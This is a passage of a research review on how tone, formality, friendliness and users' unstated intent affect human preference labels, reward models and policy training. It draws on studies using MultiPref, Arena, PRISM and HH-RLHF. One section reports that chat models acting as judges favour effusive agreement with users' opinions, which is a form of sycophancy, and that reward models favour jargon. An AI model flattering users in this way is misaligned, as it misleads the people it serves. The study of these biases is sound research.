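| is more polite | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| is more empathetic | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| is more enthusiastic | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| uses more formal language | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| uses more casual language | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| admits limitations or uncertainty | 0.01 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
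| is longer | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

For friendliness, the two parts of the score are more informative than their product. The replies differed in friendliness in 30% of MultiPref pairs, 36% of Arena pairs and 41% of PRISM pairs. Within those pairs, people chose the friendlier reply about 71% of the time in MultiPref, 53% in Arena and just over 61% in PRISM. Arena's score is low because its visitors split almost evenly, not because few pairs differed in friendliness.

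The labels split almost evenly, but there are enough of them to detect a slight preference. A 53% win rate corresponds to a score lead of about 0.12, and detecting it takes about 2,200 differing pairs. The Arena sample of 10,000 conversations contains about 3,600 such pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for the preference's strength, 0.01 to 0.03, excludes zero.

MultiPref's higher figure warrants more caution because the strength score does not adjust for length. People favoured longer replies most in MultiPref, less in PRISM and least in Arena, and their preference for friendliness followed the same order. Some of the apparent preference for friendliness may therefore be a preference for length, though three datasets are too few to estimate how much.

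PRISM allows a rough comparison of the two methods. Findeis and colleagues found that the more formal reply won nearly 65% of the pairs that differed in formality. Movva and colleagues found that the reply with the neutral, formal tone won about 54.5%. Holding length fixed may account for part of the difference. The rest may arise because the tone feature matches its name only loosely, or because it also covers partisan language. The studies agree that formality helps in PRISM and casual language hurts, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how one measures it.

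The scores also depend on how Gemini interprets each trait. Two of the researchers checked ten traits by hand on 101 Arena pairs. Friendliness was not among them, but politeness was, and the two agreed little better than chance on whether a pair differed in politeness at all (κ = 0.09). In a separate comparison of chat models, replacing Gemini with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from clearly more polite than GPT-4o, with a strength of 0.47, to less polite, at −0.22. Its friendliness score changed less, from 0.48 to 0.35. A shift of either size in the dataset scores would exceed the gap between Arena's 0.02 and MultiPref's 0.12.

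Language models differ from people when they compare responses, as well as when they judge traits. MultiPref includes GPT-4 Turbo's labels for the same pairs that people compared. Formal language had a strength of 0.17 in the model's labels, compared with 0.12 to 0.13 for non-expert raters and 0.10 to 0.11 for experts. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the model follows simpler rules of thumb. A developer who buys AI labels to save money may end up with a more formal chatbot than people would have chosen.

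### Tone among the reasons for a choice

A feature can predict a choice without being the reason for it. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) looked for the reasons directly. They gave GPT-4o 18,319 pairs from Arena with the winner marked and asked for the most likely stylistic reasons for each choice. They then had GPT-4o group the 4,469 distinct reasons it produced into broader categories. The 21 categories that each applied to at least 1% of pairs cover more than 89% of the distinct reasons.

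Reasons related to tone are relatively uncommon. Clarity appears as a reason for 48% of pairs, thoroughness for 39% and accuracy for 29%. Engagement, which includes enthusiasm, appears for 11%. Comprehension, which includes empathy, appears for 3.1%, humour for 1.4%, and "environment", a category mostly about tone and emotion, for 1.3%.

These figures probably understate how often tone matters. GPT-4o knew which reply had won and had to find something good about it, and nearly any winning reply can be described as clearer. The check with human raters has the same weakness. Fifty people online were shown which reply had won and ticked the reasons they thought explained it. They ticked GPT-4o's reason about 70% of the time, which shows that the reason was plausible but not that it swayed the original voter. Arena's prompts also lean towards technical subjects, where few people want humour or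 comfort.

The 89% is also easy to misread. It is a share of the reasons GPT-4o thought of, not of the choices those reasons explain.

Vodrahalli and colleagues also used DPO to train policies on the pairs in each category. For tone and emotion, they trained on half of the roughly 240 labelled pairs. This raised the tone and emotion score of Ministral 8B, a small open model, by 0.16 points on a scale from −3 to 3, as judged by another language model. The gains were 0.33 for humour and 0.58 for engagement, a much larger category. Even a small set of pairs can therefore shift a policy's tone if they are all labelled for tone. But the researchers compared each tuned model with the same model before training, so some of the gain may come from extra training in general.

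A user who writes casually may not want a formal reply, whatever most people prefer. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Kim et al., 2024) measured this kind of fit. One of its factors is whether a summary is as formal as the Reddit post it summarises. A factor's score is the number of pairs in which people chose the summary that had more of that factor, minus the number in which they chose the other, divided by the total. Matching formality scored 0.594, meaning people chose the better-matched summary in roughly 80% of the pairs that differed. Only matching intent scored higher, at 0.596.

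People prefer a tone that suits the occasion far more strongly than they prefer formality itself. This would help explain why the preference for formality reverses between datasets, since formal replies would do well in a discussion of abortion and badly on a forum full of jokes.

The result is less certain than its size suggests. GPT-4o judged both kinds of match, and the scores may be nearly identical because it marked poor summaries down on both. Intent here also means the post's evident purpose, which any rater can read, not something the writer left unsaid. In another of their datasets, made up of replies to questions on a forum about academic life, no factor scored above 0.248.

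Oh and colleagues also found that, on the summaries, reward models ranked the factors in an order closer to people's than the policies trained with them did. When asked to write summaries that deserved scores from 1 to 5, models mainly made the better ones longer. GPT-4o's score for length was 0.978, almost the maximum. A reward model can therefore learn a preference about tone that has little influence on what the policy writes.

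### What the named features leave unexplained

The features in the study by Movva and colleagues have an AUC 0.094 lower than the reward model's. Subtle tone that no one has a word for might account for the difference, but other explanations fit at least as well.

A simple predictor that uses the full embeddings instead of the 32 features reaches about 0.703 on average. So about a third of the gap comes from information that the features drop, some of which could be tone. The other two thirds comes from something the reward model learns from the text but the simple predictor can't get from the replies' embeddings. A longer list of features would not recover it, and prediction did not improve when Movva and colleagues raised the number of features to 128.

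The gap between the features and the reward model also varies widely between datasets. In Arena, the features recover 93% of the reward model's gain over chance, which leaves little room for the model to have learned qualities the features don't cover. In HH-RLHF, they recover only 30%, with an AUC of 0.587 against the reward model's 0.789.

The prompt, which the features ignore, may explain part of the HH-RLHF result. A reply's embedding captures how the reply sounds, but not whether the user was frustrated. When Movva and colleagues added terms that combine the prompt with the reply, the embedding predictor's score on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674. Such terms would cover whether the assistant correctly read a message like "fine, I'll redo the whole report tonight", but also anything else that makes a reply right for one prompt and wrong for another. Movva and colleagues suggest correctness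 as an explanation, which embeddings represent poorly. The reward model can also use length directly, whereas the features may capture it only in part.

The reward model's score is also not a ceiling on what people respond to. In Arena it reaches only 0.716, so much of the variation in votes remains unpredictable even for a model given the full text. This could be because visitors click carelessly, have different tastes, or have purposes that their prompts do not reveal. Using a larger reward model barely helped. On Community Alignment, one with 8 billion parameters predicted 68.7% of choices correctly, compared with 68.6% for one with 3 billion. Even a model that predicted every label correctly would not capture a wish that the raters had missed.

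## Experiments that change only the tone or the rater's view of intent

A dataset can show that friendlier replies win more often, but not that they win because they are friendlier. To test whether friendliness is the cause, a researcher can change a single cue in a reply and see whether the reward model's score changes. The two versions form a counterfactual pair. In the report example, the researcher would score the plain reply, add "What a miserable thing to find out at this hour", and score it again.

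Even this edit changes length as well as tone, because the new sentence adds ten words. A fairer test would add a neutral ten-word sentence to the plain version, such as "The old figures appear in two of the report's tables." If the warm version still scores higher, length alone can't explain the difference.

### Rewriting twice

An experiment needs hundreds of such pairs, so researchers usually have a language model write them, and it tends to change more than they asked for. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to turn negative film reviews into positive ones. One review called a film the worst movie but gave it a 2 instead of a 1 to be kind. GPT-4o changed "worst" to "best" but kept the 2, so the positive version didn't make sense. GPT-4o also corrected typos in nearly every text it rewrote, so a reward model that scored only spelling would have appeared to reward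 positive reviews.

Reber and colleagues' remedy is to rewrite the text a second time. The language model makes a plain reply warm, then makes that warm version plain again. The researcher ignores the original and compares the two rewrites, both of which now have corrected spelling:

effect of warmth = average of r(warm rewrite) − r(plain rewrite of the warm rewrite)

They prove that this average is correct if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the score simply adds to the cue's effect. Typos probably meet the first condition, but length may not. A language model that adds words to make a reply warm will probably remove them to make it plain, so the warm and plain versions will still differ in length. A test of warmth would have to match lengths separately.

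### Changing the tone of HH-RLHF

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compares two small reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant on the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF. One had been trained on three datasets for tasks such as summarising, and the other on the same three plus HH-RLHF. The model without HH-RLHF training gave the higher score to the reply people had chosen in 57% of pairs. The model with it did so in 74%, so it disagreed with the human label in 26% of the pairs in its own training data. In 8% of pairs, the extra training turned a correct ranking into a wrong one.

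Part of that 26% comes from disagreement among labelers, which Ouyang and colleagues found to be common. Many HH-RLHF pairs are also hard to tell apart. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo check every reply for 19 features, and in 73% of pairs it found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. When it did find a difference, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked correctly, but on only 34% of those that both ranked wrongly. Some of the human labels on the wrongly ranked pairs may be mistakes, or GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models may share a bias.

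To test tone, the researchers had Mistral 7B, a small language model, restyle a random 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. They focused on pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings stayed the same. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell by 3 points, to 71%, and positivity was the only feature with a statistically significant effect. When the chosen reply became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong reply rose by a factor of 1.13. When the rejected reply became more positive, those odds rose by a factor of 1.12. (The second figure is for chosen replies in the paper's prose but for rejected replies in its notation.) Both effects are small. A factor of 1.13 would raise a 10% chance of switching to about 11.2%.

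So this reward model responds weakly to tone when the meaning stays much the same. It's less clear whether this is a mistake, because the human labels belong to the original replies and nobody compared the restyled ones. Someone who had picked a cheerful reply over a flat one might also have switched after Mistral made the cheerful reply flat and the flat one cheerful. Mistral rewrote each text only once, so its other habits may have contributed to the effect. The reward model has 435 million parameters, so the result is limited evidence about much larger models.

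### Showing people the same pairs

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues rewrote their replies twice and collected new human votes on the results. They tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. Three people voted on each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority vote with the choices of four reward models and three chat models acting as judges.

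The models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, the exaggerated features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) but a positive one with a strong reward model's (+0.36). Reward models differed from people least on lists (about 15% of pairs) and most on jargon and vagueness (more than 50%). Jargon is partly a matter of tone. In one example, exercise "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" in the plain reply and "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" in the jargon-heavy one.

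To test sycophancy, the prompts contained opinions, such as the suggestion that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and one reply agreed with the user more effusively than the other. People chose the effusive reply about half the time, while the chat models chose it 75–85% of the time. The reward models chose it about as often as people did, but frequently on different prompts. They may have learned how often people prefer effusive agreement without learning which prompts they prefer it on. The votes may also be noisy. If people barely cared which reply they got, a majority of three votes would be close to random, and any model's choices would differ from it about half the time. More votes per pair would help distinguish these explanations.

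Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the features in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one reply in a pair used a list, that reply won 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. This slight preference for jargon may have had more to do with the substance of the technical replies than with their wording. Yet when little else had changed, the reward models favoured jargon far more than people did. The problem with jargon therefore seems to lie mainly in what the reward models learned from the labels, rather than in the labels themselves.

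Further training on pairs in which the exaggerated reply always lost reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little effect on overall RewardBench scores. This training makes sense for vagueness, which few people want. It would be a poor way to teach warmth, because the reward model would learn to always favor or always penalize a warm reply, whether the user wanted sympathy or the tables. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test empathy or hedging.

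### How a preference about tone grows in the policy

Many developers train the policy in rounds. In each round, the policy writes new pairs of replies, an automated judge picks the better reply in each pair, and the policy learns from those choices. A mild preference about tone can grow considerably over successive rounds.

Suppose 40% of a policy's replies are formal, and a judge picks the formal reply in 60% of the pairs where only one reply is formal. With random pairing, both replies are formal in 16% of pairs and exactly one is in 48%, so 16% + 0.6 × 48% = 44.8% of the winners are formal. If the policy copies the winners' tone after each round, about 60% of its replies will be formal after four rounds, even though the judge's preference stays the same.

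Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, looked for this kind of drift in a version of Mistral 7B. They began with 10,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset, although they call the labels human preferences. GPT-4o read each pair with the winner marked and chose the most likely reason for the preference in each of five areas, including style and tone. For tone, the options were formal, authoritative, sophisticated, engaging and familiar, and it chose formal for 39% of pairs. It had to name a tone even when the winner was simply more accurate, so this figure describes the tone of winning replies better than the reasons they were preferred.

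They then trained the policy for four rounds with two existing methods. One used a separate reward model to pick the winning replies, and the other used the policy's own probabilities. GPT-4o identified the main features of the policy's replies to a set of test prompts. Under both methods, the mix of features moved further and further from the starting policy's. The average reply also grew from 1,409 characters to 1,709 with the separate reward model and 2,412 without it.

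Kim and colleagues' correction assigns features to each new prompt before the policy answers. A classifier predicts from the prompt alone which features, such as tone and style, the user would prefer. Kim and colleagues then adjust the predictions so that each feature's overall share roughly matches its share in the original labels. For example, the classifier predicted a formal tone for 43% of new prompts, and the adjustment reduced this to 37%. GPT-4o turns the assigned features into written instructions, which the policy receives with the prompt.

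With this method, the mix of features changed little over the four rounds, and replies averaged 1,187 characters. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's replies with its own, the policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 15.2%, compared with 13.1% and 14.2% for the existing methods. Over three repeated runs, it led the stronger of the two by an average of about 1.5 points.

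The method is better at preserving the overall mix of tones than at giving each user the right one. The classifier picked the same tone as GPT-4o for 50.7% of held-out prompts, while always guessing "formal" would have matched it for roughly 39%. Assigning features at random gave a win rate of 11.6%, and using the classifier without the adjustment raised it only to 12.5%. No users judged whether the tone suited them. If the original labels had overlooked a frustrated user's wish for sympathy, the adjustment would have preserved that oversight.

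### Asking the user

An assistant that can't tell what the user wants can ask. It might answer the message about the report with, "Shall I show you which parts need changing, or would you rather talk it through first?" Preference labels seem to do little to encourage this, since Movva and colleagues found that direct advice had a 7-point advantage over clarifying questions in HH-RLHF.

The questions in those replies may have been unnecessary, or the raters may have missed an ambiguity in the prompt. But even a rater who saw the ambiguity would have had trouble judging a question about it, because the question's value depends on the user's answer and how the assistant uses it, and a normal comparison ends before the user answers.

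In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) let the conversation continue before assigning a label. They used short factual questions that people had typed into Google, many of which have more than one correct answer depending on what the person meant. For each correct answer, they simulated a user who wanted it. The model asked a clarifying question, a second language model replied as the user, and a third, trained separately, gave the final answer. A clarifying question ranked higher when more of these users got the answer they wanted.

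For comparison, Zhang and colleagues took an existing reward model, trained on more than 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, and had it rank the same clarifying questions without access to what followed. They then used DPO to train one policy on each set of rankings and tested both on 1,960 questions. The scores are F1, which rises as the final answers include more of the wanted answers and fewer wrong ones.

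| Base model | Before preference training | Reward model's rankings | Rankings by simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Training on simulated outcomes beat training on the reward model's rankings by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the single-turn format, but their method also had access to the answer each user wanted, while the reward model had neither that answer nor the later turns. A rater who was told the user's intent might have picked the useful question without seeing any further turns. In that case, the main obstacle would be the hidden intent, and a longer conversation would be just one way to reveal it. The study didn't include that comparison, and no human raters judged the questions. The table also doesn't show whether reward models prefer direct answers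 over questions, because every candidate was a question.

The simulated users may also have been too helpful. The Llama 2 policy that always asked a clarifying question scored 38.3 on prompts with only one correct answer, compared with 25.4 for a version that answered directly, even though such prompts should need little clarification. The simulated user already knew the answer. Zhang and colleagues rejected replies that stated it outright, but subtler hints could have remained.

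Deciding when to ask was harder. Zhang and colleagues trained another Llama 2 policy to choose between asking and answering, and it asked in 56% of cases. Its decisions matched human judgements of whether the prompt was ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random in the same share of cases.

### Asking at the right moment

People in conversation make sure they have understood each other by asking clarifying questions, acknowledging what someone said, or asking for more detail. Linguists call these grounding acts. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) compared how people and language models use them in emotional support, language teaching and persuasion. They gave a model the conversation up to a message from the human supporter, teacher or persuader, and had the model write that message instead. GPT-4 then classified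 the human's message and the model's.

The models' messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act. In the emotional support conversations, human supporters asked a follow-up question in 27.9% of their messages, compared with 10.8% for GPT-3.5. In one conversation, someone leaving for a new job was sad that their colleagues were upset about it. The human supporter called the situation awkward and asked if they were happy about the new position. GPT-3.5 offered understanding and reassurance but did not ask. The researchers also read 160 cases in which only the human had used a grounding act. The most common omission, at 44%, was an acknowledgement that would have shown empathy.

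Shaikh and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B to see where the gap came from. Training on example replies did not clearly change how well the model's grounding acts matched the human supporters'. During DPO the match got steadily worse, and the correlation between training steps and agreement was −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.78 for clarifications and −0.89 for acknowledgements. A likely reason is that only 13.8% of preferred replies in the preference data contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones.

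These preferences came from UltraFeedback, whose labels are synthetic, so they can't show that human raters dislike questions. Shaikh and colleagues therefore also examined existing Llama 7B models trained with human feedback, including HH-RLHF. Agreement with the human supporters fell by 42.5% after DPO and by 39.0% after reinforcement learning, which makes it less likely that synthetic labels alone are responsible. The results still don't show whether raters missed the need for a question or saw it but had only one reply to judge.

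DPO made one grounding act rarer and another more common. In the final Mistral model, follow-up questions fell from 20.0% to 16.0% of messages, but acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1%, more than the human supporters used. The larger problem was that the model used these acts at different moments from people. Instructing GPT-3.5 to ask and acknowledge more didn't fix the timing. It asked follow-up questions in 42.3% of messages, one and a half times the human supporters' rate, but its agreement with them on when to ask reached a kappa of only 0.26. Two people agreed with each other at 0.36, so even a model that perfectly imitated one supporter would often differ from another. These are 2023 models, and newer ones may behave differently. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), a later benchmark, includes 432 prompts that need no grounding act among its 1,740 tasks.

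### Rewarding where the conversation leads

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied the idea of simulated future turns to longer tasks: editing documents, writing code and solving mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini played a user with a goal that the assistant couldn't see. To score a reply, the researchers let the conversation run on for a few turns, several times over, and averaged the results:

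conversation score = task success − length penalty + interactivity

The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write. Another language model rates interactivity, meaning how engaging the assistant is.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words but doesn't say how to handle capitals, punctuation or common words. One reply gives finished code that lowercases everything and removes common words. The other asks about these details first. A language model that judged only immediate helpfulness rated the finished code higher, although it was wrong for this user. The score based on future turns was much higher for the question, because the user's answer led to code that passed every test.

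This case suggests that the judge can't detect the benefit of a question from one turn. A broader comparison on document editing, by Wu and colleagues, supports that reading. Models trained on a mix of success, length and interactivity did worse when that mix was scored immediately than when it was scored after simulated future turns. This comparison isolates the effect of the format better than the one by Zhang and colleagues, because both versions use the same scoring formula. But language models simulated the users and rated interactivity, so we can infer little about what human raters would notice.

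Learning to ask for clarification also made Wu and colleagues' model ask more often when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for Llama 3.1 8B, the model it was built on, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 online workers write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with an assistant. Each worker used the researchers' model, the original Llama, or the original Llama with instructions to ask questions. Compared with the original Llama, satisfaction with the researchers' model was 17.6% higher and people finished 10.4% faster. They finished 15.6% faster than with the version told to ask questions, which one worker criticised for repeating the same ones. Real people were judging help with their own writing, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely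 on the simulated users. But none of the assistants had been trained on raters' comparisons of replies for these writing tasks. The gain could come partly from extra training on collaborative writing, not only from looking ahead, and a model trained on ordinary pairwise labels for the same tasks might have achieved some of it.

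## Outside raters compared with the users themselves

Participants in the writing study by Wu and colleagues judged help with their own work, whereas most raters judge someone else's conversation. To see how much this difference matters, researchers have asked outsiders to rate conversations that users had already rated.

*Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) compared outside raters with users for four chatbots built before ChatGPT. In 1,920 conversations, crowd workers acted out an assigned emotional situation with one of the chatbots and then rated the chatbot. Three new workers read each transcript and answered the same questions. Their overall ratings had a correlation of only 0.32 with the users' ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When the ratings were averaged for each chatbot, the correlation was 0.97, so the outsiders could still tell a poor chatbot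 from a good one, although the rank order matched less well. The users' ratings also depended on whether the assigned situation was a happy one, but the outsiders' ratings showed no such effect.

GPT-4 rated the same transcripts using detailed instructions, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the users'. So the human readers missed, or didn't report, some of the evidence in the transcripts about what users thought. This is weak evidence about implicit intent, however, because the users were role-playing, and someone acting out a bad day has few unstated wishes for an outsider to miss.

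### Style as the user felt it

Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, collected 314 conversations between crowd workers and either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B. Half were about an emotional experience of the worker's own and half were about an assigned topic, such as the piano. Afterwards, each user rated from 1 to 5 how much they had liked the conversation and how similar the system's speaking style was to their own. The researchers call the second rating subjective similarity. Three outsiders then answered the same questions about 96 of the conversations, imagining themselves as the user. The researchers call the average of the outsiders' similarity ratings objective similarity, although it is still a matter of opinion.

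| Correlation between … | Emotional experiences | Assigned topics |
|---|---|---|
| user's similarity rating and user's preference | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| outsiders' similarity rating and user's preference | −0.19 | 0.19 |
| outsiders' similarity rating and user's similarity rating | −0.28 | 0.01 |
| outsiders' preference and user's preference | 0.14 | 0.35 |

Only the user's own sense of similarity tracked the user's preference. Of the six correlations that involve outsiders, only the 0.35 is statistically significant. (The paper's prose gives 0.28 where its table has 0.19.)

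In one conversation about taxes, the user began formally, while the system used "Ah" and "huh" in its replies, and the user gradually became more casual. The user rated the similarity of style at 2, while the outside raters' average was 4.33. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the outside raters noticed the two styles converging, whereas the user had felt obliged to adjust.

But the 0.75 probably overstates how much style matters, because the same person answered both questions right after the conversation, and someone who enjoyed a chat may rate everything about it highly. Users' ratings of the system's empathy were almost as closely related to their preference, at 0.74.

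### One overall impression

Psychologists call it a halo effect when a rater's judgements of separate qualities merge into one overall impression. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) found a strong halo effect among outside raters. In the study, 124 crowd workers read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and rated 18 qualities of the recommender from 1 to 5. Each conversation received about five sets of ratings.

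The researchers first estimated reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the conversations rather than from the raters' habits or chance.

| Quality | One rater | Average of about five raters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Usefulness | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Understanding | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Attentiveness | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Explainability | 0.19 | 0.55 |
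| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 |

Ratings of rapport and humanness, the qualities closest to tone, are the least reliable. By the standard formula for averaging, it would take about 16 raters to measure humanness as reliably as five measure accuracy.

Ratings of most of the other qualities rose and fell together. Satisfaction, trust, and the intentions to use the system and to buy something were the most closely correlated. Accuracy, understanding, ease of use and usefulness formed another group. Müller and colleagues conclude that raters were largely giving one overall judgment, whichever quality they were scoring. If so, a developer who asks raters to score attentiveness separately may mostly get the overall rating again.

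Ratings of rapport and humanness correlated only weakly with this general verdict, so raters may have judged these qualities separately. The low reliability of these ratings could also explain the weak correlations, because noise weakens any correlation. The study didn't collect ratings from the original film-seekers, so it can't show whether they would have distinguished these qualities any better.

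### Coaches and the people they coach

Expert raters might be able to match users' own ratings despite being outsiders. In *Substance over Style* (Srinivas, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 31 people each talked to five versions of a health-coaching chatbot about a concern they picked from a list, such as sleep or fitness. The users answered 19 questions about each of the 155 conversations, on a scale from 1 to 5. Three professional coaches and a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then answered the same questions from the transcripts. The figures below are intraclass correlations, which are 1 when two sets of scores are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

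| What the questions were about | Experts and users | Gemini and users | Experts and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Working alliance (the bond between coach and client) | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Motivational interviewing (helping clients find their own reasons to change) | 0.25 | 0.26 | −0.09 |
| Goal setting | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

The experts' ratings matched users' ratings fairly well on three of the four topics, but much less well on motivational interviewing. Gemini came closest to users on goal setting, where a reader can check whether a goal is specific and has a deadline, and did worst on the bond between coach and client. The experts matched users better than Gemini did, whereas in the earlier result GPT-4 predicted users' ratings better than human readers did. However, those human readers were crowd workers, while the experts here were coaches with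 4 to 46 years of experience.

Experts and users may also want different things from a coach. In interviews before the study, the coaches said it was important to understand a client's motivations. Yet users who said the chatbot had helped them explore their motivation were less satisfied with it, after adjusting for their other answers. Srinivas and colleagues think this may be because users also felt that the version that asked most about motivation asked too many questions. A coach reading the transcript might approve of questioning that the user disliked.

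### Missing knowledge or noise

A rater and a user might disagree because the rater doesn't know something the user knows, such as a purpose that never appears in the text. They might also disagree because both answer so inconsistently that their answers would differ even if they knew the same things. More raters would fix the second problem, but not the first.

Measuring how often raters agree with one another, and how often users agree with their own earlier answers, can separate these explanations. If raters keep choosing the warm reply to the message about the report while the user keeps choosing the plain one, noise can't explain the disagreement. But there may be no hidden knowledge behind it if raters split and the user's choice changes from day to day.

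In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one reply in each pair drew on personal details about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 of the comparisons without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same reply in 68.0% of them. They did so in 73.9% of cases where they had first called a reply much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. They could also answer "about the same", which presumably counted as a change, so outright reversals were rarer than these figures suggest.

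A simple model shows what 68% implies. Suppose a user leans towards one reply in every pair and picks it 80% of the time. Two answers from this user will agree if both follow the lean or both go against it, which happens with probability

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

An outsider who knew the user's leanings perfectly would therefore match a single label only 80% of the time. If raters are as noisy as users, and two raters agree on 68% of pairs, then raters and users who always leaned the same way would also agree on 68%. If they agreed on only 56%, noise couldn't explain the difference, and they would be leaning the same way on about two thirds of pairs and opposite ways on the rest.

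By this standard, the results on style are weak evidence about hidden knowledge. The outsiders' agreement with one another on stylistic similarity was −0.07 for emotional experiences and 0.09 for assigned topics, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With agreement that low, they could hardly have agreed with the user either, whatever the user knew.

Noise also explains a good part of the gap that Svikhnushina and Pu found. Agreement among their outsiders on the overall rating was 0.11 on the same scale. If Svikhnushina and Pu averaged the three ratings for each conversation, the average of an unlimited number of outsiders would have correlated at about 0.6 with the users' ratings, almost exactly what GPT-4 achieved. The rest of the gap could come from noise in the users' ratings or from things the transcript doesn't contain. Because adding outside raters would itself narrow the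 gap, a test of user signals needs a second rater's label as a control.

Raters can be more consistent than this. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) asked three communication experts to judge supportive messages, partly by how understood, validated or cared for each one would make its recipient feel. On the questions about how the recipient would feel, the experts agreed at an average kappa of 0.60. They agreed well on things they could point to in the text, such as practical advice (0.77), and much less on whether a reply conveyed an understanding of the person's experiences and feelings (0.29).

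High agreement means the raters aren't answering at random, but they could still be wrong about the recipient, because experts with similar training can make the same mistake. To find out, we would need the recipient's own answers.

Research on recognising emotions gives some idea of what outsiders miss. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) reports that outsiders read some messages in customer-service chats as neutral although the people who wrote them said they were annoyed. The message about the report could easily be one of these. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested models trained on observers' emotion labels against people's reports of their own feelings. The models predicted how pleasant the feeling was moderately well, with an agreement score of about 0.3, but could not predict how calm or agitated the person was. When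 the subject mattered personally to the speaker, the score for pleasantness rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. Outsiders may therefore do better with a user who is visibly upset than with one who is mildly fed up.

Even a stable disagreement between a rater and a user doesn't prove that the rater lacks information, because the two may have different tastes. A researcher could test this by telling raters what the user wanted and seeing whether the gap closes. The nearest evidence comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which a language model that could see the relevant personal details picked the user's choice in only 59.6% of the clear cases and chose the personalised reply much more often than users did. So knowing facts about a user doesn't guarantee knowing when the user wants them mentioned.

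### When the user has no settled preference

All of this assumes that there is a preference to find, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels don't record one. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

One of Ghafouri and colleagues' datasets contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13.2 points higher than the other half, so the inconsistency was not random noise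 around a common average.

This doesn't show that the new verdicts are right. Someone who rates nearly everything at 100 will look consistent because their scores barely vary. Removing inconsistent annotators may therefore also remove some of the people who draw distinctions. The 18.6% also comes from harm ratings, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for tone.

Users' own ratings can be inconsistent too. In PRISM, the other dataset, participants scored replies in their own conversations. One participant said "Hello" on three occasions, received the same greeting each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100, though a greeting gives a user very little to have a preference about. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 19.9%. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 of the inconsistent cases in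 which the prompt and reply were identical. They attributed 25 to the absence of any real preference and 14 to preferences made up on the spot. Because they selected these cases for being inconsistent, the proportions don't apply to PRISM as a whole, where about four in five repeated ratings were reasonably close.

Users can also miss cues in their own conversations. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), people used three versions of a physical activity coaching chatbot, one of which was deliberately unempathetic. Some participants rated that version the most empathetic, although the researchers thought the difference was obvious. Users may therefore be poor judges of which chatbot used warmer language, even though they know best whether a reply felt warm to them.

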